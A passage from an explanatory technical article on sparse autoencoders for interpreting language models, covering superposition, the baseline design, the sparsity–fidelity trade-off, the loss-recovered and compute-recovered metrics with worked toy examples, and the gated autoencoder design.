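# Sparse autoencoder designs and the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity

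## Sparse autoencoders and the trade between sparsity and fidelity

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates that state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that people can understand these entries one at a time, even where they cannot understand the raw numbers. The fewer entries the autoencoder may use, the more information the approximation loses, and most designs since 2024 are attempts to improve this trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

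### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a vector of numbers, which a stack of layers updates in turn. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector, and this running total is called the residual stream. An activation is a vector that the model computes at one layer for one token, such as the residual stream after layer 12 or the neuron values inside one MLP.

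Single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One suspected cause is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons and gives each feature its own direction in activation space. A feature is a concept or direction that the model itself uses, such as "this text is in Arabic script". A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) set out to address superposition in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*.

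Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, deliberately produced superposition by training a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones at oblique angles. This causes interference, since one active feature then looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but rare features are seldom active at the same time and a nonlinearity can filter out small amounts of noise. For real language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, leave open whether it is true or only useful to assume.

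Bricken and colleagues tried to train language models whose neurons were readable from the start, going as far as models in which only one neuron is active at a time, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the best achievable prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training on next-token prediction favours the polysemantic neuron. The activations therefore have to be decomposed after training, by a method that can find more directions than there are dimensions, which rules out older tools such as principal component analysis.

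### The standard autoencoder

The design that later papers treat as their baseline comes from Bricken and colleagues. Write x for an activation with n numbers. The encoder turns x into a longer list z of M numbers, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

E is a matrix with M rows, D is a matrix with M columns, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction in activation space. The columns of D form the dictionary, and M, the number of latents, is the dictionary size. A latent may or may not capture a feature, but many papers use "feature" for both.

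Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over many activations. The squared distance rewards faithful reconstruction. The other term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent values multiplied by a coefficient λ, and it pushes latents towards zero. What researchers would like to penalise is the number of active latents, but a count moves in jumps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow. The sum of the values is a differentiable stand-in.

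A case with two dimensions and three latents can be done by hand. Let both entries of b be zero, and let the weights be these:

| Latent | Direction in D | Encoder weights in E | Offset in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −3/4) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−4/3, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (5/3, 5/4) | −5 |

For the activation (3, 4), latent 1 computes 3 − 3 = 0, latent 2 computes −4 + 4 = 0, and latent 3 computes 5 + 5 − 5 = 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction from one latent. The activation (3, 0) switches on only latent 1, and (0, 4) only latent 2, so the encoder separates three directions in a two-dimensional space.

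With more latents than dimensions, an activation can always be written in more than one way. For example, (3, 4) is also 3 times direction 1 plus 4 times direction 2, with no error. But those latent values sum to 7, compared with 5 for latent 3 alone, so the L1 penalty makes the one-latent version the better solution.

The encoder weights in the table have to differ from the decoder directions. If they were the same (and c were zero), the input (3, 4) would set the latents to 3, 4 and 5, and the decoder would return (6, 8), twice the right answer. Bricken and colleagues also saw this difference in trained autoencoders, where the encoder weights of latents with similar directions tilt away from one another. In a replication that appeared alongside the paper, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction (1 would mean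 they are parallel).

The autoencoder still needs a constraint on the length of each direction. Multiplying direction 3 by ten, to (6, 8), and dividing the latent's value by ten, to 0.5, leaves the reconstruction unchanged and the same latent active, but cuts the penalty to a tenth. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that training could shrink the penalty this way indefinitely without making anything sparser. To prevent this, they follow Bricken and colleagues in holding every column of D to length one.

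### Why sparsity costs fidelity

L0, the average number of latents active per token, measures sparsity, and a lower L0 means a sparser code. Over the activations (3, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 4), the toy autoencoder has an L0 of 1. Reconstruction error, the squared distance between x and x̂, measures fidelity. Some papers normalise this error. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) divides it by the error of always predicting the mean activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting the mean.

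Now give the toy an activation that fits its dictionary less neatly, (3, 5). One exact answer is latent 3 at 5 and latent 2 at 1. The encoder above gets 6.25 and 1, for an error of about 1.6, because a single linear map followed by a ReLU is only an approximate solver. Set the encoder aside, then, and ask which latent values minimise the training loss with these three directions:

| λ | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Active latents | Squared error |
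|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.36 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 2 | 0.036 |
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 3.6 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3.6 |

Latent 1 stays at zero throughout. Raising λ eventually removes a latent, and the error rises. Part of that rise is unavoidable because no multiple of (0.6, 0.8) equals (3, 5); the closest one, with the latent at 5.8, leaves an error of 0.36. The rest comes from the L1 penalty, which keeps the remaining latent at 4. This underestimate is called shrinkage, and the gated design was built to remove it. Shrinkage causes nine tenths of the error in the last row. A design that kept the same latent but set it to 5.8 would be as sparse as the baseline, with a tenth of the error.

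Part of the trade-off is unavoidable because of geometry. With k latents active, the reconstruction must lie in the space spanned by their k directions (shifted by b), and any part of the input outside that space becomes error. Allowing more active latents reduces this error, until k approaches the number of dimensions and reconstruction becomes trivial.

A larger dictionary also helps, because it offers more sets of k directions to choose from. Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and fitted a formula that estimates their normalised error from the dictionary size and the number of active latents. For a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 with 32 active and 0.34 with 128 active. With 32 active and a dictionary 128 times larger, or about 16.8 million latents, it gives about 0.30, a larger reduction than from quadrupling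 the number of active latents.

Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent, because it could have a separate latent for each possible activation. It would have the best possible L0 and reconstruction error but explain nothing. L0 and error are therefore sensible measures only while the dictionary is small relative to the variety of activations it must describe.

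### Drawing and comparing frontiers

A single trained autoencoder gives one point, its L0 plotted against its error or another measure of fidelity. To see the whole trade-off, researchers train a series of autoencoders that differ only in λ and plot their points. The curve through the best points is the sparsity–fidelity frontier, which shows the best fidelity the design reaches at each L0 for a given dictionary size and training budget. Values of λ can't be used to compare papers. Bricken and colleagues, for instance, average the squared error over the entries of the vector but sum the penalty, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues sum both, so the same λ gives the penalty a different weight relative to the error in each paper.

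One design beats another if its frontier is better at every L0. The comparison is meaningful only if both are trained on the same layer of the same model. Gao and colleagues found that, with 32 active latents, larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so changing the model alone moves the curve. Both designs must also use the same training tokens and the same test tokens. They also need either equal dictionary sizes or equal compute. These can differ, because a training step for a gated autoencoder takes up to 1.5 times as much compute as a step for a standard one with the same number of latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore gave the standard autoencoder 50% more latents in their comparison, which puts their own design at a disadvantage and makes its better results more believable.

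*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of this kind. It covers seven designs with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, trained on one middle layer each of Gemma-2-2B (a small open model from Google) and Pythia-160M (a smaller research model). Every autoencoder was trained on the same amount of data. This makes designs comparable at a given size, but larger dictionaries used more compute, so the gains from size were not measured at equal compute.

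Their results also show why comparing designs at a single sparsity is not enough. On loss recovered, a measure of fidelity, the designs differ clearly when L0 is below 100, but most perform about the same between 100 and 500. The standard ReLU autoencoder does worst. A researcher who tested only at L0 = 300 could therefore conclude that design hardly matters, even though it makes a clear difference at L0 = 40. Karvonen and colleagues advise training at several L0 values between 20 and 200. Because λ does not fix L0 exactly, two designs rarely have results at the same L0, so Gao and colleagues had to interpolate to compare designs at L0 = 128.

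Frontiers also depend on the training recipe. Some curves in the gated paper are non-monotonic, with fidelity falling as more latents become active, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues attribute to training difficulties. A small gap between two designs may reflect a better learning rate for one of them.

Nominal dictionary size can also mislead because some latents are dead, meaning they have stopped activating on any input. In practice, Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. Bricken and colleagues checked 100 million examples and found 168 dead latents out of 4,096, which is tolerable. The problem was worse at larger scale. Gao and colleagues cite an Anthropic autoencoder in which 12 million of 34 million latents were alive, and they saw up to 90% of latents die without the countermeasures used with their TopK design. Much of the compute used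 to train such an autoencoder goes to latents it doesn't use. A new design may therefore perform better than another of equal nominal size simply because more of its latents survive. This is a real gain in efficiency, but it doesn't show that the design chooses or scales latents better.

### From the 2023 baseline to the new designs

Researchers began applying the method to language models in earnest in 2023. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of the authors then scored latents and neurons for interpretability on a 14-point scale, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0 and the median latent, judged over separate ranges of its activity, scored 12. A preprint by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues that same year gave early evidence that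 the approach also worked on somewhat larger models. Bricken and colleagues also plotted L0 against the loss of the model with the autoencoder in place, and improving that curve became the usual test of a new design.

Later designs change almost every part of the baseline. Gated autoencoders separate the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of how active they are. TopK autoencoders drop the L1 penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each token. BatchTopK keeps an average of k latents per token across a batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent and set the latent to zero below it. End-to-end training measures the autoencoder's effect on the language model's output, while the baseline measures only how well it reconstructs the activation. Matryoshka autoencoders nest small dictionaries inside larger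 ones and require each to reconstruct the activation on its own. Crosscoders use one set of latents to reconstruct several layers at once.

The practical test for all of these designs is how much worse the model predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's activation during the forward pass. When Gao and colleagues inserted their 16-million-latent TopK autoencoder into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute, even though the autoencoder was among the largest anyone had trained and had a good normalised error. The question is whether gains on the sparsity–fidelity frontier since 2024 are narrowing this gap in loss, and how much of it remains.

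## Measuring what is lost: loss recovered and compute recovered

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.0 means that the right token typically gets a probability of e⁻², about 13.5%. At a loss of 3.0 it gets about 5%. The loss gap is the loss with an autoencoder inserted minus the loss of the unaltered model on the same texts:

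loss gap = L_inserted − L_orig

Reconstruction error is an unreliable substitute for the loss gap because squared distance treats every direction in activation space alike, and the later layers do not. An autoencoder could miss a small component that determines the next token, or a large one that no later layer uses. Gao and colleagues found that the loss gap follows a clean power law in the reconstruction error when L0 is held constant and only the dictionary size varies. This relationship did not hold when they changed the number of active latents in a trained autoencoder at test time.

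The loss gap is the right thing to measure, but its units are hard to interpret. Whether a gap of 0.1 is small depends on what else would raise the loss by that much, and researchers make this comparison in two ways.

### Loss recovered and the zero-ablation baseline

The older way compares the damage from the autoencoder with the damage from deleting the activation altogether:

loss recovered = 1 − (L_inserted − L_orig) / (L_zero − L_orig)

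Here L_zero is the loss when a vector of zeros replaces the activation (zero ablation). A score of 100% means that using the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the activation does not increase the loss, and 0% means that it increases the loss as much as zero ablation does. Bricken and colleagues reported this fraction in 2023, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues also used it for the gated design.

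The problem with loss recovered is its denominator. The residual stream is the only route from the earlier layers to the later ones, so setting it to zero at every token gives the later layers the same input everywhere. The model then predicts the same distribution over next tokens regardless of the text. Guessing uniformly among 100,000 tokens gives a loss of ln 100,000, about 11.5. A model with a zeroed residual stream can do worse, because it may assign high probability to the wrong tokens.

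If a model has an original loss of 2.0 and a zero-ablation loss of 13, an autoencoder that raises the loss to 3.0 adds 1 out of a possible 11, so it scores 91%. Yet the typical probability of the right token falls from 13.5% to 5%, and any unrelated, much weaker model with a loss of 3.0 would get the same score. Leo Gao made this point with real models in an online discussion of the gated paper. He said that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, probably recovers 90% of GPT-4's loss on this measure, but nobody would say that GPT-2 explains 90% of what GPT-4 can do.

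The baseline also depends on where the autoencoder is inserted. Zeroing the output of a single attention block or MLP removes only that block's contribution, and the residual stream still carries everything else, so L_zero is much closer to L_orig than when the residual stream itself is zeroed. If zeroing one MLP raised the invented model's loss only to 2.2, an autoencoder with a loss gap of 0.1 would score 50%, whereas the same gap in the residual stream scores 99%. Percentages for MLP and residual-stream autoencoders therefore can't be compared directly, even within one model.

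The best-known example of a misleading loss recovered score comes from an autoencoder trained on GPT-4. It scored 98.2%, but left GPT-4 with the loss of a model trained on a tenth of the compute. Gao and colleagues report the 98.2% in a footnote, "for completeness". OpenAI's announcement of the paper, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), lists the compute result among the limitations and adds that a full map of the concepts in a frontier model may need billions or trillions of latents. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the 10% figure to show how much loss an autoencoder adds.

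### Converting loss into compute

Compute recovered is the fraction of the original training compute at which a model of the same family would reach the loss seen with the autoencoder inserted. To work it out, one needs a scaling law, a fitted curve that predicts a model's loss from the resources that went into training it. The usual choice comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who trained several hundred language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced a model named Chinchilla. Their formula for a model with P parameters and T training tokens is

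L = E + A/P^α + B/T^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains no matter how large the model is or how long it trains, because text is not fully predictable. (This E is a single number, not the encoder matrix of the previous section.) The other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little data. The fitted values are E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training compute C is roughly proportional to P times T. For a given budget there is a best way to divide it between parameters and data, at the point where a little more of either would reduce the loss equally. Along that path both terms shrink at the same rate, and the formula collapses to one in C alone:

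L = E + K/C^a, with a = αβ/(α + β) ≈ 0.154

K is a constant, and it cancels when one divides the compute for one loss by the compute for another. That leaves the conversion:

compute recovered = ((L_orig − E) / (L_inserted − E))^(1/a)

The exponent 1/a is about 6.5, so small differences in loss become large differences in compute. In the invented case above, with an original loss of 2.0 and an inserted loss of 3.0, the ratio in brackets is 0.31/1.31, or 0.24. Raising it to the power 6.5 gives less than 0.01%, so inserting the autoencoder with 91% loss recovered is equivalent to losing more than 99.99% of the training compute. An autoencoder with an inserted loss of 2.1 scores 99% on loss recovered and about 16% on compute recovered.

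Running the formula backwards gives the loss that each level of compute recovered requires, again for an original loss of 2.0 and a zero-ablation loss of 13:

| Compute recovered | Inserted loss | Loss gap | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.005 | 0.005 | 99.95% |
| 50% | 2.035 | 0.035 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 2.13 | 0.13 | 98.8% |
| 1% | 2.32 | 0.32 | 97.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.59 | 0.59 | 94.7% |

These figures are illustrative, but GPT-4's measured scores, 98.2% loss recovered and 10% compute recovered, are close to the third row. As compute recovered rises from 0.1% to nearly 100%, loss recovered only rises from 94.7% to nearly 100%, so a plot of loss recovered with an axis from 0 to 100% squeezes that whole range into a thin strip at the top.

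The same loss gap also lowers compute recovered more in a better model. If an autoencoder adds 0.3 to the loss, compute recovered is about 33% for a weak model with an original loss of 3.3, but about 1% for the model at 2.0. The stronger model is close to the irreducible loss, where each improvement took a great deal of training, so adding 0.3 to its loss undoes much more of that training. This matters for any claim that autoencoders are improving over time, because compute recovered falls if researchers move to stronger models while the loss gap stays the same.

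### How far to trust the conversion

The formula is less exact than it looks, mainly because of E. The result depends on how far the original loss lies above E, and in the invented model that distance is only 0.31. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-fitted the formula to data extracted from a figure in the original paper and got an E of about 1.82 and exponents that put a at about 0.178. With those constants, the same autoencoder with an inserted loss of 2.1 recovers about 8% of the compute instead of 16%, and the one at 3.0 recovers about 0.003%. A twofold difference in compute recovered may therefore mean nothing when it comes from a published curve rather than one fitted to the model's own family.

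Both sets of constants are also specific to one tokeniser and one body of text. A tokeniser that cuts text into longer pieces makes each token harder to predict, which raises the loss per token without making the model worse. Source code is easier to predict than prose. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, has said that going from a loss of 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. He is right, but the formula can't be applied to his first example because 1.5 is below the fitted E. A model can reach such a loss on easy text, which the curve does not describe.

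The one-variable curve assumes that the model was trained with the best split between parameters and data. Many developers instead train a smaller model on far more tokens, because it takes less compute to run afterwards, and such a model does not lie on the curve. Bushnaq has suggested keeping the number of training tokens fixed and asking how many parameters a model would need to reach the inserted loss, which avoids part of this problem.

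The two versions can be compared on the invented model. At the best split, 0.14 of its 0.31 reducible loss comes from limited parameters and 0.17 from limited data. With the data fixed, only the first part can vary. An inserted loss of 2.1 then corresponds to (0.14/0.24)^(1/0.34), or about 20% of the parameters, close to the 16% of compute found before. For an inserted loss of 3.0, the fixed-data version gives 0.2%, more than twenty times the earlier figure. The choice of version therefore matters mainly for poor autoencoders, and the result for 3.0 is only precise enough to report as "under 1%".

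Unlike outside researchers, Gao and colleagues had a series of models of increasing size that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, so they could compare GPT-4 with models of the same kind. Their 10% figure therefore deserves more trust than a conversion that applies the Chinchilla constants to another model, although they report it as a single round number without an error range.

### A target of 90%

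The idea of grading an explanation by training compute is older than the GPT-4 result. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used it in August 2023 in comments under an essay by Charbel-Raphaël (2023), *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Greenblatt was describing what "very ambitious success" would look like for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network from its components upwards. Researchers would split the model into parts, pick one at random, and nearly always understand it well enough to account for 90% of the optimisation that training had applied to it. Roughly, they should be able to use the explanation to build a model that works as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute.

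He guessed that this would require a loss explained "well above 99%". His guess fits the table above, where the invented model requires 99.95%. He added the condition that the unexplained part should not be predictably more important, per bit, than the explained part. Otherwise an explanation could pass the test while leaving out the behaviour that a safety researcher was looking for.

The explanation would also be long. Greenblatt expected it to be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model, which for a model of a trillion parameters means at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He thought human concepts allow only limited compression. For comparison, a ten-word label for each of the 16 million latents in OpenAI's autoencoder would total 160 million words, and those labels would cover only one layer and would not describe how the latents interact.

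An explanation has to be judged on its length as well as its fidelity, because fidelity alone is trivial to achieve. A copy of the model's weights "explains" all of its performance, and the ordinary coordinates of an activation reconstruct it perfectly. Compute recovered should therefore be reported alongside a measure of simplicity, as reconstruction error is with L0.

In 2023 the field was far from the target. Greenblatt complained that explanations typically reproduced the performance of far smaller models, even when researchers had picked the parts that were easiest to explain. His example was an explanation of curve detectors, units in an image-recognition network that respond to curved edges. It accounted for about 50% of the loss, which he thought probably corresponded to well under 10% of the optimisation. Charbel-Raphaël later reviewed his own essay and conceded that sparse autoencoders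 had worked better than he had expected, but he kept this objection, writing that they can reconstruct only a much smaller model than the one they are meant to explain.

Researchers disagree about how much of the loss an explanation needs to recover. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written dialogue by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023), Greenblatt proposed 99% as a rough threshold for large models. In the comments, the alignment researcher John Wentworth found this reasonable for everyday work but thought some cases might need a figure much closer to 100%. He suggested working on whatever the current explanation leaves out until it reaches 99%. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that people had tried this, and that their explanations stopped being sparse because they ended up including a large part of the model. He suspected that the last few percent reflect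 real messiness in the network rather than a defect of the methods, and he doubted that useful applications require 99%.

Better autoencoders could settle part of their disagreement. If Wentworth is right, improved designs should keep raising compute recovered at a fixed L0. If Shah is right, compute recovered should stop rising before it reaches the target, or keep rising only as L0 rises towards the number of dimensions.

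### The dispute over the measure

When Gao criticised zero ablation in the discussion of the gated paper, he suggested measuring what he called the compute efficiency hit, which is how much less compute one would need to train a second model to the loss that the first has with the autoencoder inserted. In one reply, the gated paper's team called zero ablation "pretty sketchy", especially for the residual stream, and in another they explained that they had kept it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. They pointed out that it made no difference to their own conclusion, because L_orig and L_zero are the same for gated and standard autoencoders compared at the same place in the same model, so any rescaling preserves the order. They also added the raw losses to the revised paper so that readers could rescale them.

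This is a fair defence of using loss recovered to rank designs, but it doesn't support using the metric to measure how much of the model a single autoencoder captures, because that measurement doesn't compare one autoencoder with another.

One practical objection to Gao's alternative was that it can't be calculated from the autoencoder alone. It also requires knowing how smaller language models perform, and precise scaling laws take a lot of work to fit. Gao replied that smaller models need little compute compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. This seems right for families with published models of several sizes, which can be compared directly without a formula. For example, a set of early autoencoders for GPT-2 small raised the loss from about 3.3 to just under 3.6. A commenter recalled that a rise of 0.3 is roughly the difference between the 2.8-billion-parameter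 and 410-million-parameter models in the Pythia family. The autoencoders' creators had described their reconstruction scores as pretty good, but the scores look worse when compared to the effect of using a model one-seventh the size. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 and Pythia had different training data.

Another objection was that the compute measure is hard to compare across places in the model, because an autoencoder on an attention output barely affects the loss, while one on the residual stream affects it a great deal. Gao replied that different places do hold information of different importance, so every measure of this kind has the problem. The person who raised the objection then withdrew it, noting that one could rescale the compute figure too.

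Some researchers behind the gated paper would have preferred mean ablation, which replaces each activation with the average activation instead of zeros. This keeps the inputs to later layers within their usual range, so the loss rises less and the denominator shrinks. But it requires choosing which texts to average over. In the residual stream the improvement is also limited, because a constant input still forces the same prediction at every token, and that prediction can at best match the overall frequency of each token. If mean ablation gave the invented model a loss of 8 instead of 13, the autoencoder at 3.0 would score 83% instead of 91%, and the one at 2.1 would score 98.3% instead of 99.1%. These scores are a little less inflated, but they still compress the differences that matter. The dialogue by ryan_greenblatt and colleagues makes the same point about GPT-4, using a similarly strict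 baseline that predicts only from how common each token or pair of tokens is. Even against that baseline, explaining less than 98% of GPT-4's performance means dropping to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

KL divergence measures how far the model's whole output distribution moves when the autoencoder is inserted, and it needs no ablation baseline. Gao and colleagues report it alongside the loss. But it does not solve the problem of scale. According to an objection in the same online debate, a large model can lose most of its internal machinery and still predict common tokens roughly correctly, so the same KL divergence would represent far more damage in GPT-4 than in GPT-2.

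After OpenAI published the GPT-4 result, Bushnaq tried to apply the compute measure to autoencoders in general. Using Chinchilla curves, he estimated that most of them recover between 1% and 10% of the original compute, or less. OpenAI's 10% was the best score that he knew of, and he said he would be surprised if anyone had reached 50% on a model good enough to have much performance to lose. He cautioned that these estimates were rough, because most papers did not report enough for him to convert their results. Converting loss recovered back into a loss requires both the original loss and the baseline. His figures are also for a single autoencoder at a single layer. Tracing a computation through the model requires inserting several at once, and their errors may add up.

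Replies to Bushnaq largely accepted the complaint about loss recovered but questioned whether loss on ordinary web text is the right quantity to convert into compute. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the gated paper, had already raised this issue in the comments on the 2023 dialogue. He argued that if a researcher wants to explain how a model does one narrow task, the autoencoder's performance on all other text is irrelevant. He also thought that the abilities relevant to safety might appear abruptly from one generation of models to the next. In that case, GPT-4 with an autoencoder inserted could have the average loss of a weaker model and still have abilities that the weaker model lacks.

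Compute recovered is limited as a measure because two models with the same average loss may fail on different tokens. The 10% figure measures the size of the damage to GPT-4 in units that allow comparison, but it does not imply that the autoencoder preserved the part of GPT-4 that a smaller model would have learned.

Greenblatt accepted the first point and proposed a test based on it, using a set of programming problems on which GPT-3.5 does half as well as GPT-4. An explanation that preserved 80% of GPT-4's accuracy on these problems would have to contain something that GPT-3.5 lacks. But he thought that preserving 80% of the accuracy would be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text, because success on such tasks is sensitive to small faults. He was sceptical that abrupt jumps in ability would make much difference. Others in the later debate suggested inserting an autoencoder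 and comparing scores on each category of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, or talking to the degraded model to find out how it had become worse.

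## Gated autoencoders

A team at Google DeepMind published the gated design in April 2024 to remove the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes.

### Where shrinkage comes from

Take an autoencoder with a single latent and an input that it would reconstruct perfectly by setting the latent to 1. If the latent's value is f, the squared error is (1 − f)² and the penalty is λf, so training minimises

(1 − f)² + λf

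The derivative, −2(1 − f) + λ, is zero at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the latent settles at 1/2, half its true value. The loss there is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, compared with 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The latent is active in both cases, so the less accurate reconstruction is no sparser.

If the true value is g instead of 1, the same calculation gives f = g − λ/2. (This is why the latent in the earlier toy example stopped at 4 instead of 5.8 when λ was 3.6.) The penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak latents lose the largest share of their value. With λ = 1, a latent that should be 10 comes out at 9.5, and one that should be 0.4 comes out at 0. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, derived this result a couple of months before the gated paper and trained autoencoders on every layer of Pythia-70M to check that the effect occurs in practice.

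Wright and Sharkey proposed fine-tuning the autoencoder after training to correct the values. Rajamanoharan and colleagues object that fine-tuning all the parameters would lose the sparsity or the interpretable directions. Fine-tuning only some parameters leaves the penalty's other distortions uncorrected, so the group changed the training instead.

### Two paths through the encoder

The baseline encoder does two jobs with one number. Whether a latent is above zero determines if it is active, and its value determines how much of its direction goes into the reconstruction. The L1 penalty is useful for the choice of latents but distorts their values. The gated encoder computes the two separately:

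p = E(x − b) + c

m = ReLU(E′(x − b) + c′)

zᵢ = mᵢ if pᵢ > 0, and 0 otherwise

The gate p determines which latents are active, and m estimates their size. The decoder is the same as before.

A second full encoder matrix would add 50% to the autoencoder's parameters. To avoid this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues make each row of E′ a copy of the same row of E multiplied by e to the power rᵢ, where rᵢ is learned. Each latent then needs only two extra parameters, rᵢ and its second offset c′ᵢ. For 131,072 latents on the residual stream of Gemma-7B, which has 3,072 dimensions, that is about 262,000 extra parameters, compared with 403 million for a separate matrix. With shared weights, the two paths are equivalent to one encoder with a JumpReLU activation function. A later design trains such an encoder directly.

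A toy case that Neel Nanda contributed to the paper shows another possible advantage of the second offset. Suppose a latent's encoder direction gives readings around 2 when a feature is present, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When the feature is absent, interference from other features gives readings around 0, with a standard deviation of 1. A ReLU latent has one threshold, which is also the zero point for measuring its value. With the threshold at 0, it measures correctly but activates half the time when the feature is absent. Moving the threshold to 1 reduces this to 16% of the time, but the latent now measures from 1, and doubling the result to compensate is right only for a reading of 2. A reading of 1.5 comes out as 1, and a reading of 3 as 4. A gated latent can switch on at 1 and still measure from 0, so it gives the correct value for all three readings. Nanda warns that nobody has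 tested this explanation on real models and that it "could be totally off".

### Training the gate

The gate is a step function, which is flat everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent cannot adjust it through the reconstruction error. A penalty on the number of open gates would have the same problem. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore train with a loss of three terms:

‖x − x̂(z)‖² + λ‖ReLU(p)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(p))‖²

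The first term is the main reconstruction error, with no penalty on the sizes m. The L1 penalty applies to the positive part of p, which does have a gradient. With these two terms alone, the only training signal reaching the gate's offsets would push them down, and the gates would close. The auxiliary term counters this by using the positive part of p as the latent values and penalizing the decoder's error in reconstructing the activation from them. A gate then stays open if its latent helps with reconstruction.

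The penalty and the auxiliary term together apply the baseline loss to the gate, so p still shrinks. In the one-latent case with λ = 1 and a true value of 1, p settles at 1/2. But the gate depends only on the sign of p, so it is open and m can reach 1. The design therefore corrects the values of latents that remain active, but it still loses the weakest ones. A latent with a true value of 0.4, for example, disappears because its gate closes.

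The decoder in the auxiliary term is a frozen copy: it has the current values of D and b but passes no gradient back to them. Otherwise, training would partly fit the dictionary to the shrunken values in p, and the penalty would again influence parameters that aren't involved in choosing latents. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), much of the same team trained gated autoencoders without the freeze, using a version of the L1 penalty that rescaling the dictionary cannot reduce. These had a similar trade-off to the original and did not need resampling, the periodic restarting of dead latents that the original recipe relied on. Since the team made both changes at once, the result doesn't show what unfreezing alone would do under the new penalty.

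Running the decoder twice increases the compute needed for a training step by up to 50%. Total training time usually increases much less, because most of it goes to producing the language model's activations or reading them from disk.

### The experiments

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated and baseline autoencoders on GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. They used the MLP neurons of GELU-1L, a one-layer model similar to the one Bricken and colleagues had studied. In the two larger models they used MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream, at five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma, for a total of 28 sites across the three models. Each training run used between 1.2 and 1.6 billion activations. Most of the gated dictionaries had 131,072 latents and most of the baselines had 196,608, to equalise compute. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with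 Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, the peer-reviewed version by Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, adds a baseline of equal size on GELU-1L. The gated design outperforms this baseline by more than it outperforms the compute-matched one.

At many of these places, the gated autoencoder matched the baseline's loss recovered with about half as many active latents. The main text reports an improvement everywhere, but an appendix lists one exception among the MLP and residual-stream results for Gemma. The detailed results suggest that it is the MLP output at layer 27, where with about 20 active latents the loss gap is 1.38 for the gated autoencoder and 1.17 for the baseline. At least 94% of the latents were dead in both, so the difference probably reflects failed training more than the designs.

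For the attention output at the same layer, a baseline autoencoder with almost no active latents scored 121% on loss recovered, meaning the model predicted better with the autoencoder inserted than without it. The team found that the text they used differed from Gemma's training data, and that on this text even replacing the attention output with its average lowered the loss.
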